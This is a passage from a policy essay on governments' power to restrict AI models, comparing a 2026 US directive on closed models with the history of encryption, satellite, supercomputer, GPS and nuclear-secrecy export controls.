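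Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Governments would have to make political concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a huge AI campus from Washington, but had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A guarantee would also be hard to enforce, because a government that feared an imminent cyberattack would probably act first and consult afterwards.

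For organisations that provide essential services, the authors recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and a tested open-weight fallback on local servers. They stress storing the weights locally because a government can close a download site as easily as a subscription service. This is the most useful part of their advice because it is inexpensive, protects against a supplier's bankruptcy as well as a foreign order, and doesn't depend on predicting what the US government will do. Its long-term weakness is that the best open-weight models come from China, which could stop their publication.

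### Could a frontier developer move?

A developer might not escape its own government by moving abroad, because a state can also have power over a foreign company by controlling its access to a market or supplier. If Anthropic responded to another directive by moving to Paris, it would need to take its models with it, and BIS could try to stop the transfer of the weights within hours by sending another is-informed letter. Even if the weights left lawfully, American export law would still apply to them as US-origin items.

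The company could leave its models behind and train a new one in France. It would need tens of thousands of chips. BIS doesn't generally require licences for chips going to a French company, but the abandoned Diffusion Rule shows that BIS believes it could require them. The company would also need a site with well over 100 megawatts of power, which can take years to arrange, and enough researchers willing to emigrate. It would fall behind its competitors in the meantime.

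Moving abroad wouldn't protect a developer's American business either. TikTok had headquarters in Los Angeles and Singapore, but Congress forced its sale because its owner was Chinese. A developer in Paris that still sold to American customers would depend on American cloud companies and app stores, and American officials could exclude it from government contracts more easily than they could exclude a domestic company. The developer would also face a new regulator with express powers to inspect its weights and take its model off the market.

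Relocation is more realistic for people who haven't built a frontier company yet. Researchers can leave one by one and start again elsewhere with their general expertise, unless their government stops them at the border, as China reportedly did with Manus's founders. An established developer can more plausibly build its next data centre abroad, or threaten to, than relocate. Building abroad would spread its risks but give a second government some power over the company without removing the first government's.

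## Why did export controls on encryption give way in the 1990s?

For most of the 1990s, the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country, even though people could copy it for free and foreign programmers could write their own. It largely stopped trying in January 2000. This history often comes up in arguments about AI, and ISACA's *when intelligence becomes a controlled capability* drew the comparison after the June 2026 directive. The controls were only partly a failure, though many people remember them as a complete one.

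Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials worried mainly that good encryption abroad would reduce what the National Security Agency (NSA) could learn from intercepting foreign communications. The State Department therefore kept encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks, body armour and radar. The entry, quoted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey 1996), covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

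### What a 40-bit limit meant

An ordinary software company had little hope of getting a licence to export strong encryption. In 1992 the NSA and a software publishers' association agreed, as a compromise, that products with keys of no more than 40 bits would get quick approval. Congress never voted for the 40-bit cap, although Freethink's *Governing AGI* attributes it to lawmakers.

An encryption key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are eight possible three-bit keys and sixteen four-bit keys. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and someone who can only guess must try half of them on average. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key, the length used in the American government's own standard cipher, DES, has 65,536 times as many.

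Researchers showed in a series of public challenges how little protection these lengths gave.

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French researcher, with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, with about 250 computers | 3.5 hours |
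| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers with thousands of computers | 96 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine, with help from volunteers' computers | 22 hours |

The foundation's machine tried about 90 billion keys per second. At that speed it could test every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in about nine days. Testing every 128-bit key would have taken about 10²⁰ years.

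Companies responded to the controls by selling weaker encryption abroad. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere, though many Americans also used the weaker version because it was easier to obtain. In 1996, Lotus gave the foreign edition of its Notes software 64-bit keys, but attached 24 bits of each key to the message in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA therefore had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else faced about 17 million times as many possibilities. Swedish officials and politicians who relied on Notes were unhappy to learn of this in 1997.

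### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and copies soon went abroad. The next year, volunteers outside the United States released a second version with a 128-bit cipher designed in Switzerland. Federal prosecutors in California spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, an offence that carried up to ten years in prison. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

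By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not restrict the export of printed code. PGP's supporters exported a later version the same way in 1997. They shipped thousands of printed pages to Europe, where more than 70 volunteers spent over 1,000 hours scanning them and correcting the scanned text to produce a working program.

The Clinton administration also tried to get access through product design. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key but give law enforcement and intelligence agencies what Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT* calls "backdoor" access. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with a key unique to that chip. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine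 the halves, recover the call's key and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. The receiving chip checked the block of data meant to give investigators the key with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a dishonest user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts. The call would then go through with strong encryption and no usable key for investigators. The flaw embarrassed the government, but weak demand was a bigger problem. Use of the chip was voluntary, and few people, especially abroad, wanted a telephone to which the US government held the keys. The government ended up buying most of the phones.

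### Is source code speech?

Three people sued over the controls, and the courts gave them three different answers. All three cases concerned human-readable source code.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the code for several strong ciphers. The department said he could, but when he asked about a diskette containing the same code, it classified the diskette as a munition. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) mocked the distinction, since people abroad could type in the code from the book.

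Richey, the trial judge, ruled against Karn in March 1996. The arms export statute barred ordinary review of the classification, much as ECRA does for Commerce's decisions today, so only Karn's constitutional claims remained. Richey assumed without deciding that source code is speech, but upheld the control because the government wanted to restrict what the code could do rather than the ideas in it. Under a test the Supreme Court had used for draft-card burning, such a rule stands if it serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Karn argued that foreigners could already get the same ciphers online, but Richey refused to second-guess the president on foreign policy. He found it rational to treat the disk and the book differently because retyping the code takes time, though PGP's volunteers soon showed that the delay was only weeks or months. An appeals court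 sent the case back after the government changed its rules, and Karn dropped it in 2000 once he could export the disk.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export controls in court and won, but his case set no binding precedent. The government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turned a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, his academic paper about it, or a set of instructions in English. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, then struck down the State Department's rules and later the Commerce Department's, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's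 *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the district judge by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only the code's function, but Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove the code's protection as speech. The licensing scheme was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. She held it unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

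Fletcher emphasised that the ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is speech. She also expressed no opinion on whether object code, the form a computer runs, is speech, although Mark and Scher say the court rejected that idea. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had treated the exception as the rule, since most people who receive encryption code want to use it rather than read it.

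The ruling lasted less than five months before the Ninth Circuit voted, on 30 September 1999, to rehear the case with a larger panel, and Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the opinion. The opinion no longer binds any court, though a judge may still find it persuasive. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. According to Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, she relied on a government lawyer's promises that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules.

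Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. He lost in the trial court in 1998, but the Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He added that courts should consider what the code does in deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. Martin did not decide whether it had done so, and returned the case to the trial court to consider the new export rules.

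*Junger* still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In a comment published by LinuxSecurity, Junger noted the irony that he had lost at first and ended up with the leading case, while Bernstein had won twice. But *Junger* protects source code without striking down any export control, and no appellate ruling against the encryption controls remains in force.

### From munition to ordinary export

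In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. This relaxed the restrictions less than it appeared to. Fletcher explains that Commerce denied encryption software the usual exceptions for published software and for products already available abroad. Posting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

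Commerce did raise the limit to 56 bits, but only for companies that promised to build "key recovery" into their products within two years. Key recovery would have let investigators obtain users' keys, so the administration was pursuing Clipper's aim through licence conditions. At the end of 1998, five months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours, Commerce dropped the condition for 56-bit products.

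The White House announced a much larger change in September 1999, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government.

Some controls remain. Encryption has its own entries on the Commerce Control List, and exporters of some products must submit them for classification and wait 30 days before selling them widely. Certain network equipment needs a licence if the buyer is a government outside a list of mostly allied countries. Sales to embargoed countries are restricted. Published source code is almost entirely free of controls, and since 2021 it has required notice to officials only if it uses non-standard cryptography.

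### Why did officials relent?

Foreign competition had weakened the case for the controls. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The next year the American government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard. But foreign competition can't explain the timing, because Karn had already made this argument in 1995 and officials had answered that the controls were still worthwhile.

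Commercial pressure explains the timing better. Online shopping and banking grew quickly in the late 1990s and needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing foreign customers who knew the export versions were weak. By 1999, a House bill to lift most of the controls had more than 250 sponsors, a majority of the chamber. If the White House had refused to relax the controls, Congress might have done so itself.

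The court cases probably mattered most for published source code. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the Ninth Circuit's ruling, if it survived, would force the administration and Congress to reconsider their whole approach. The White House announced its new policy four months later. But retail products are mostly object code, and no appeals court had held that object code was speech. The litigation therefore doesn't explain why officials freed retail products too.

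The intelligence agencies may also have decided that they could tolerate strong encryption. An agency that can't break a cipher can still steal a message before the sender encrypts it, or exploit a flaw in the product. The administration's September 1999 proposals included $80 million for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. They prove that the agency adapted, but not that it already considered these methods sufficient in 1999. Most likely, business and Congress forced the change, and the agencies accepted it more easily because they had other ways to get information.

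### Did the controls fail?

The usual verdict is that the controls failed. PGP spread around the world within a year or so, foreign companies sold strong products, and the people the NSA most wanted to overhear could obtain either. In *H200*, Lewis argues similarly that export controls in general can make a rival's products more expensive and worse, but not by enough to justify the harm to American companies.

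The controls look more successful if their purpose was to delay the spread of encryption. The government's case never depended on keeping encryption from everyone. Richey accepted that without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have had more encryption products to choose from. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, and for about eight years American companies exported their best-selling software with weak encryption or none. PGP was free but hard to use, and few people encrypted their email.

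It is unclear how much of this delay the controls caused. Encryption also slowed the computers of the time, and websites had to pay for the certificates it required. Most web pages travelled unencrypted until about 2017, long after the controls had ended. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years without keeping it from anyone determined to get it.

The delay in lifting the controls weakened security years later, a harm nobody considered at the time. Software makers left the old export-grade options in their products after 2000. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using them, and could then break the weak key for about $100. They demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website.

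### How closed AI models compare

A closed model is much easier to control than PGP was. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide in an evening, while Zimmermann could not have recalled copies of PGP. A provider can also give foreigners a weaker version and strengthen it later without leaving old copies in use for 15 years. This advantage disappears if a developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them.

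Foreign supply is, for now, a smaller problem for controls on AI than it was for controls on encryption. One student wrote Snuffle, but training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and a large staff. A Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key was as good as an American one, whereas the best open-weight models have recently been several months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Many of those customers probably chose them for their price. The figure shows that foreign models are good enough for much work, which matters for American companies' sales, but not that they can do everything the strongest American models can.

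Dangerous models are harder to identify than strong encryption. Officials could set a limit of 40 bits because the length of a key determines almost exactly how long a guessing attack will take. No comparable number exists for a model. The deleted entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, relied on the computing power used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

The speech cases give AI developers only limited help. Martin and Fletcher protected source code because people write it for other people to read, but nobody reads a model's weights. A developer might do better to base its argument on the text a model produces. If a court treated access to a model as speech, the June 2026 directive would have the three defects Fletcher found in the encryption rules, because it set no deadline for licence decisions, gave officials wide discretion and was exempt from ordinary court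 review.

Big companies have been reluctant to sue in both periods. The people who challenged the encryption controls were an engineer, a student and a law professor, and the company that challenged the 2026 directive was a small customer of Anthropic's. Fletcher quotes a 1996 National Research Council report in which software makers said they avoided criticising the controls because they were "at the mercy" of the officials who ran them. The government also changed its position both times before a higher court could give a final ruling.

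The most important difference between controls on encryption and controls on AI models is what a delay achieves. The NSA lost information mainly as encryption became common, so it gained something from every year in which most people's messages stayed readable, even if a few careful targets used PGP. But one capable group could do serious damage with a model that can find and exploit software flaws, so slowing the model's spread among ordinary customers does little good if that group can get it anyway.

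## What do satellites, supercomputers and nuclear secrecy show about such controls?

Anyone with a computer could copy encryption software, so its history is a poor guide to controls on things that are hard to make. The United States has also tried to control commercial satellites, supercomputers and the signals of its own navigation satellites. It retreated on all three, at different speeds and for different reasons. Its controls on nuclear weapons information date from 1946 and are still in force.

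### Commercial satellites

*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) reports that American law has treated communications satellites as weapons for most of the time since 1976. ITAR stands for the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's arms export rules. The Commerce Department took over commercial satellites in 1996. That year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, and an insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches. Engineers from the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes allegedly helped China find the causes of this failure and an earlier one. Members of Congress feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles, and in 1998 Congress passed a law returning satellites to the arms list from March 1999.

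The arms rules covered components as well as finished satellites. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that no other space-faring country treated all commercial satellites and related items as munitions. The United States was also the only country that controlled the re-export of foreign satellites containing its parts. A French company that used one American component therefore needed US permission to launch from China, which was under an American arms embargo. The 1998 law also barred the president from removing satellites from the list, so officials couldn't relax the rules as the technology spread.

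In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, supposedly built without American parts. Its market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review, although the first ITAR-free satellite didn't fly until April 2005.

Estimates of the damage to American companies vary widely. Their trade group said their share of the world market had fallen from 75% to 45% in under two years (*U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls*, Los Angeles Times, 2000). A 2007 assessment led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which Hoffner cites, found a fall from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Companies told its researchers that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The Space Review put satellite makers' losses since 1999 at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion.

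Hoffner gives good reasons to doubt that the rules caused most of the decline. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Customers had therefore ordered many of the satellites in the 1996–98 baseline while the same arms rules applied. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also bankrupted some American satellite companies. The American share had reached 69% by 2013, a year before the rules changed. The best-selling ITAR-free model turned out to contain American parts, whose makers had failed to get licences.

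The American share might still have been higher under looser rules, and some foreign companies did avoid American suppliers. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, 257 respondents said the controls had encouraged foreign organisations to design out American parts or avoid buying them. Only 23 said the controls had led to production or research moving abroad. The responding companies had an interest in looser rules, and so a reason to report harm, which makes the low relocation figure more informative.

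By 2012 the Defense and State Departments wanted to move ordinary communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites back under the Commerce Department's export controls. They argued that foreign suppliers already sold equivalents, so strict controls wouldn't stop other countries from developing satellites. The controls also reduced what American officials could learn about foreign space programmes, because buyers who avoided American parts didn't apply for American licences. Congress agreed in the defence act for 2013, and the change took effect in November 2014.

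Congress insisted on keeping the embargo on China, which still covers foreign satellites with any American content. Hoffner thinks this made the reform politically possible. The reform ended most of the burden on sales to allies but kept the restriction that had motivated the 1998 law. Nobody has shown how much the embargo slowed China, which has built a large space industry without American satellites.

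### Supercomputers and rising thresholds

The Commerce Department controlled supercomputer exports using a speed threshold measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to send a faster machine to a country such as China or Russia. The main changes below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

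| Date | Threshold for China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| Announced July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Much of this increase was unavoidable because a new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit. Under that limit, Commerce would have had to license ordinary office machines.

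Buyers could also link many small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One Indian organisation on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. Clusters weren't perfect substitutes, because they were much harder to operate than to assemble. A 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they didn't match a single high-performance computer.

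Officials also raised the limit faster than the technology required. In January 2002 the White House justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by saying that ten companies would soon sell servers of about that speed. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO checked with all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The idea had come from an industry coalition's letter, and Commerce hadn't formally studied foreign supply. An earlier GAO review had found that the president's report implied more foreign competition than the evidence supported.

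Changing the unit didn't solve this problem. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure called weighted teraflops and set the new limit at 0.75. Auditors couldn't work out why officials had chosen that number, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions since 2002. Under the new limit, all but one could have gone to countries such as China without a licence.

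The limits were also hard to enforce. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and took two years to agree to move them to a commercial centre in the same town. By early 2002, American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers.

Today's chip rules handle clusters better because they cover the components and, since November 2026, the total computing power that restricted customers rent at a data centre. Ordinary hardware still catches up with the thresholds. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, was fast enough to fall under the 2023 rules, and the company made a slower version for China.

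Thresholds for training runs are likely to go out of date even sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch only the largest models would have to rise a thousandfold in five years, half the time it took for supercomputers. If the European Union leaves its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, more and more unremarkable models will exceed it.

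Raising a threshold also has a drawback, because more efficient training already lets developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that needs slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model today could train an equally capable one in two years with about an eighth as many. California's threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the later model, even if the state never raised it.

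*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that governments only need to control the moving frontier, because whoever has the most computing power can use it to build defences against older models. This is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can find and fix first. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine or treatment may take much longer to produce than the model that helped an attacker. Gupta and Reddie object that because officials have never defined the harm a computing threshold should prevent, they can easily renegotiate it when industrial priorities change. The 2002 increase is a good example of this.

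### Satellite navigation

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is the closest precedent for withdrawing API access, because the United States provides a service without handing over the satellites. The government used to deliberately add errors to the civilian signal that military receivers could correct. President Clinton ended this practice, called Selective Availability, on 1 May 2000. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* said civilian users would be able to locate themselves up to ten times more accurately.

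Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of losing GPS led Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. The dates support this argument for Europe. European interest went back to the 1980s, according to Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, and the European Commission set out its plan in February 1999. According to the EUR-Lex summary of that plan, dependence on GPS raised strategic questions because Europe didn't control the system. Europe had committed the initial funding by 2002, as Aviation Today (2002) reported, about two years after Clinton's decision improved the civilian signal. If poor accuracy had been the main reason for Galileo, that improvement should have weakened the project. Europe also wanted the industrial benefits, so fear of losing GPS is only part of the explanation.

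The evidence about China is thinner. China launched its first BeiDou satellite in late 2000, so it had decided to build the system before Clinton's announcement. But a military rival would have wanted its own navigation system however well Washington treated civilian users. Moscow had been launching navigation satellites since 1982.

The United States was slow to give up the ability to degrade the GPS signal, announcing only in September 2007 that its next generation of satellites would lack the feature. A federal advisory board had concluded that keeping it caused mistrust abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Anthropic's foreign customers are in a similar position to the one foreign GPS users were in, because the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 directive but kept the right to impose it again.

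Building a substitute took a long time, however. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, almost 18 years after the Commission's plan, and BeiDou reached worldwide coverage in 2020. A government that controls a service can therefore keep its leverage for years after its customers decide to leave. Customers of a closed AI model can leave much sooner if they will accept an open-weight model that is some months behind.

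### Nuclear secrets and private inventors

Physicists began nuclear secrecy themselves. According to a history quoted by Mark and Scher, Leo Szilard and others withheld a finding in 1940 that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Spies reduced the value of the official secrecy that followed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, reports one author's conclusion that even security like that at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, wouldn't keep rival AI teams far behind.

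The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about producing the material for them, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law restricts it without anyone having to classify it first. The government reads the law as covering even ideas that a private person works out alone.

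The government tested that reading in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish his article. In March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, forbade publication. He thought that the article might help another country build the bomb sooner and that the harm would be irreversible. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November.

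The injunction delayed one magazine by about six months, and no appeals court decided whether it was lawful. Mark and Scher explain that courts presume such an order unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A hydrogen bomb design gave the government about as strong a case as it could have had. The government would have more trouble justifying an order against a paper on training AI models, because most of the paper's uses would be harmless.

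The patent system gives the government a much less public way to stop inventors from disclosing their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies impose secrecy orders on patent applications that affect national security. The patent office then withholds the patent, and an inventor who discloses the idea can go to prison for up to two years. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

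The act applies even to people who have never worked for the government. In 1978 Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler they had developed in their own time. They complained to the press, and officials lifted the order later that year. Inventors must obey such orders but can then seek compensation.

A secrecy order is a poor tool against a frontier developer because it depends on a patent application, and AI companies can keep their training methods as trade secrets instead. A law modelled on the restricted data rules for nuclear secrets would avoid this problem, but it would have to cover thousands of researchers in many countries who are used to publishing. By contrast, government laboratories employed most of the people who knew the nuclear secrets.

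Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there is no public report of a terrorist group obtaining one. Secrecy probably isn't the main reason so few countries have them, because a design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires large, conspicuous plants. Advocates of chip controls often compare chips with these materials, since a training method is useless without hardware. The comparison is weaker for a trained model's weights, which someone can steal and run on far fewer chips than training required.

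### From COCOM to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, a committee founded in 1949. Its members kept a common list of restricted goods, and the group could block a member's export. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology after 1989 as evidence that the controls worked. But central planning would have held back Soviet industry anyway, and some restricted goods still got through. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

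COCOM ended in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to license. They must report some refusals, but another member may still sell the same product to the same buyer. Members must agree unanimously to change the lists, and Russia is a member, so the United States has negotiated its controls on chipmaking equipment directly with Japan and the Netherlands.

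Supercomputers were easier to control while few countries made them. The United States and Japan, the two main suppliers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. When the United States raised its export limits alone in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own by less. The United States again acted without its partners in January 2002, setting a limit of 190,000 MTOPS, which they adopted that December, according to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). By contrast, when the United States alone tightened its rules on satellite exports, European companies could keep selling theirs.

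There is no common policy on closed models for countries to join. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the June 2026 directive restricted access to a running service. The directive also cut off the allies whose cooperation a lasting control would need.

### Which controls lasted?

| Technology | Ease of copying | Suppliers | Foreign substitutes | Allied participation | Suppliers' dependence on the state as customer | Result |
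|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellites | Hard | A few large firms | Good ones from Europe | Little | Moderate | Eased in 2014, except for China |
| Supercomputers | Hard at the top, but clusters were easy to build | Mainly American and Japanese firms | Few top machines; many clusters | Strong at first, then looser | Moderate | Limit raised nearly a thousandfold by 2002 |
| GPS | Very hard | The US government | Russia's system; later Galileo and BeiDou | None | The state owned it | Degradation ended in 2000 |
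| Nuclear weapons information | Easy to copy, hard to use | Government laboratories and contractors | Other states' programmes | Strong on materials | Almost total | Still in force |
| Encryption | Very easy | Many | Plentiful | Partial | Low | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
| AI chips | Very hard | A few designers, one main manufacturer | Improving Chinese chips | Partial, mainly on equipment | Low | In force, but often rewritten |
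| Closed AI models | Hard unless the weights leak | A few | Open-weight models some months behind | None in June 2026 | Low | Lifted after 18 days |

Of the five older controls, only nuclear secrecy has lasted largely intact. Nuclear technology had few suppliers, allies supported controls on materials, and the state was almost the only customer, so no large industry was losing foreign sales and lobbying for change. Satellites and supercomputers were both hard to make, but that wasn't enough to keep the restrictions on them in place. Officials relaxed those controls as substitutes appeared, and sometimes earlier because companies expected substitutes to appear.

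On these measures, controls on AI chips are in a stronger position than controls on encryption were. But Nvidia sells mostly to private customers, and its lobbying has already helped change the rules. Closed models have closer substitutes than chips do, and controls on them have less allied support, although developers can withdraw the models in an evening.

Five cases can't show which of these features matters most. Nuclear secrecy differs from the others in several ways at once, including one the table omits, which is that governments will give up a great deal to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A lasting control isn't necessarily effective either, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen designs. Hatz argues that we can still draw warnings from nuclear history where the technologies differ, and the older cases are most useful as warnings. They are good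 evidence against leaving a computing threshold unchanged for ten years, but we can't use them to predict how long a ban on Nvidia's best chips will hold.
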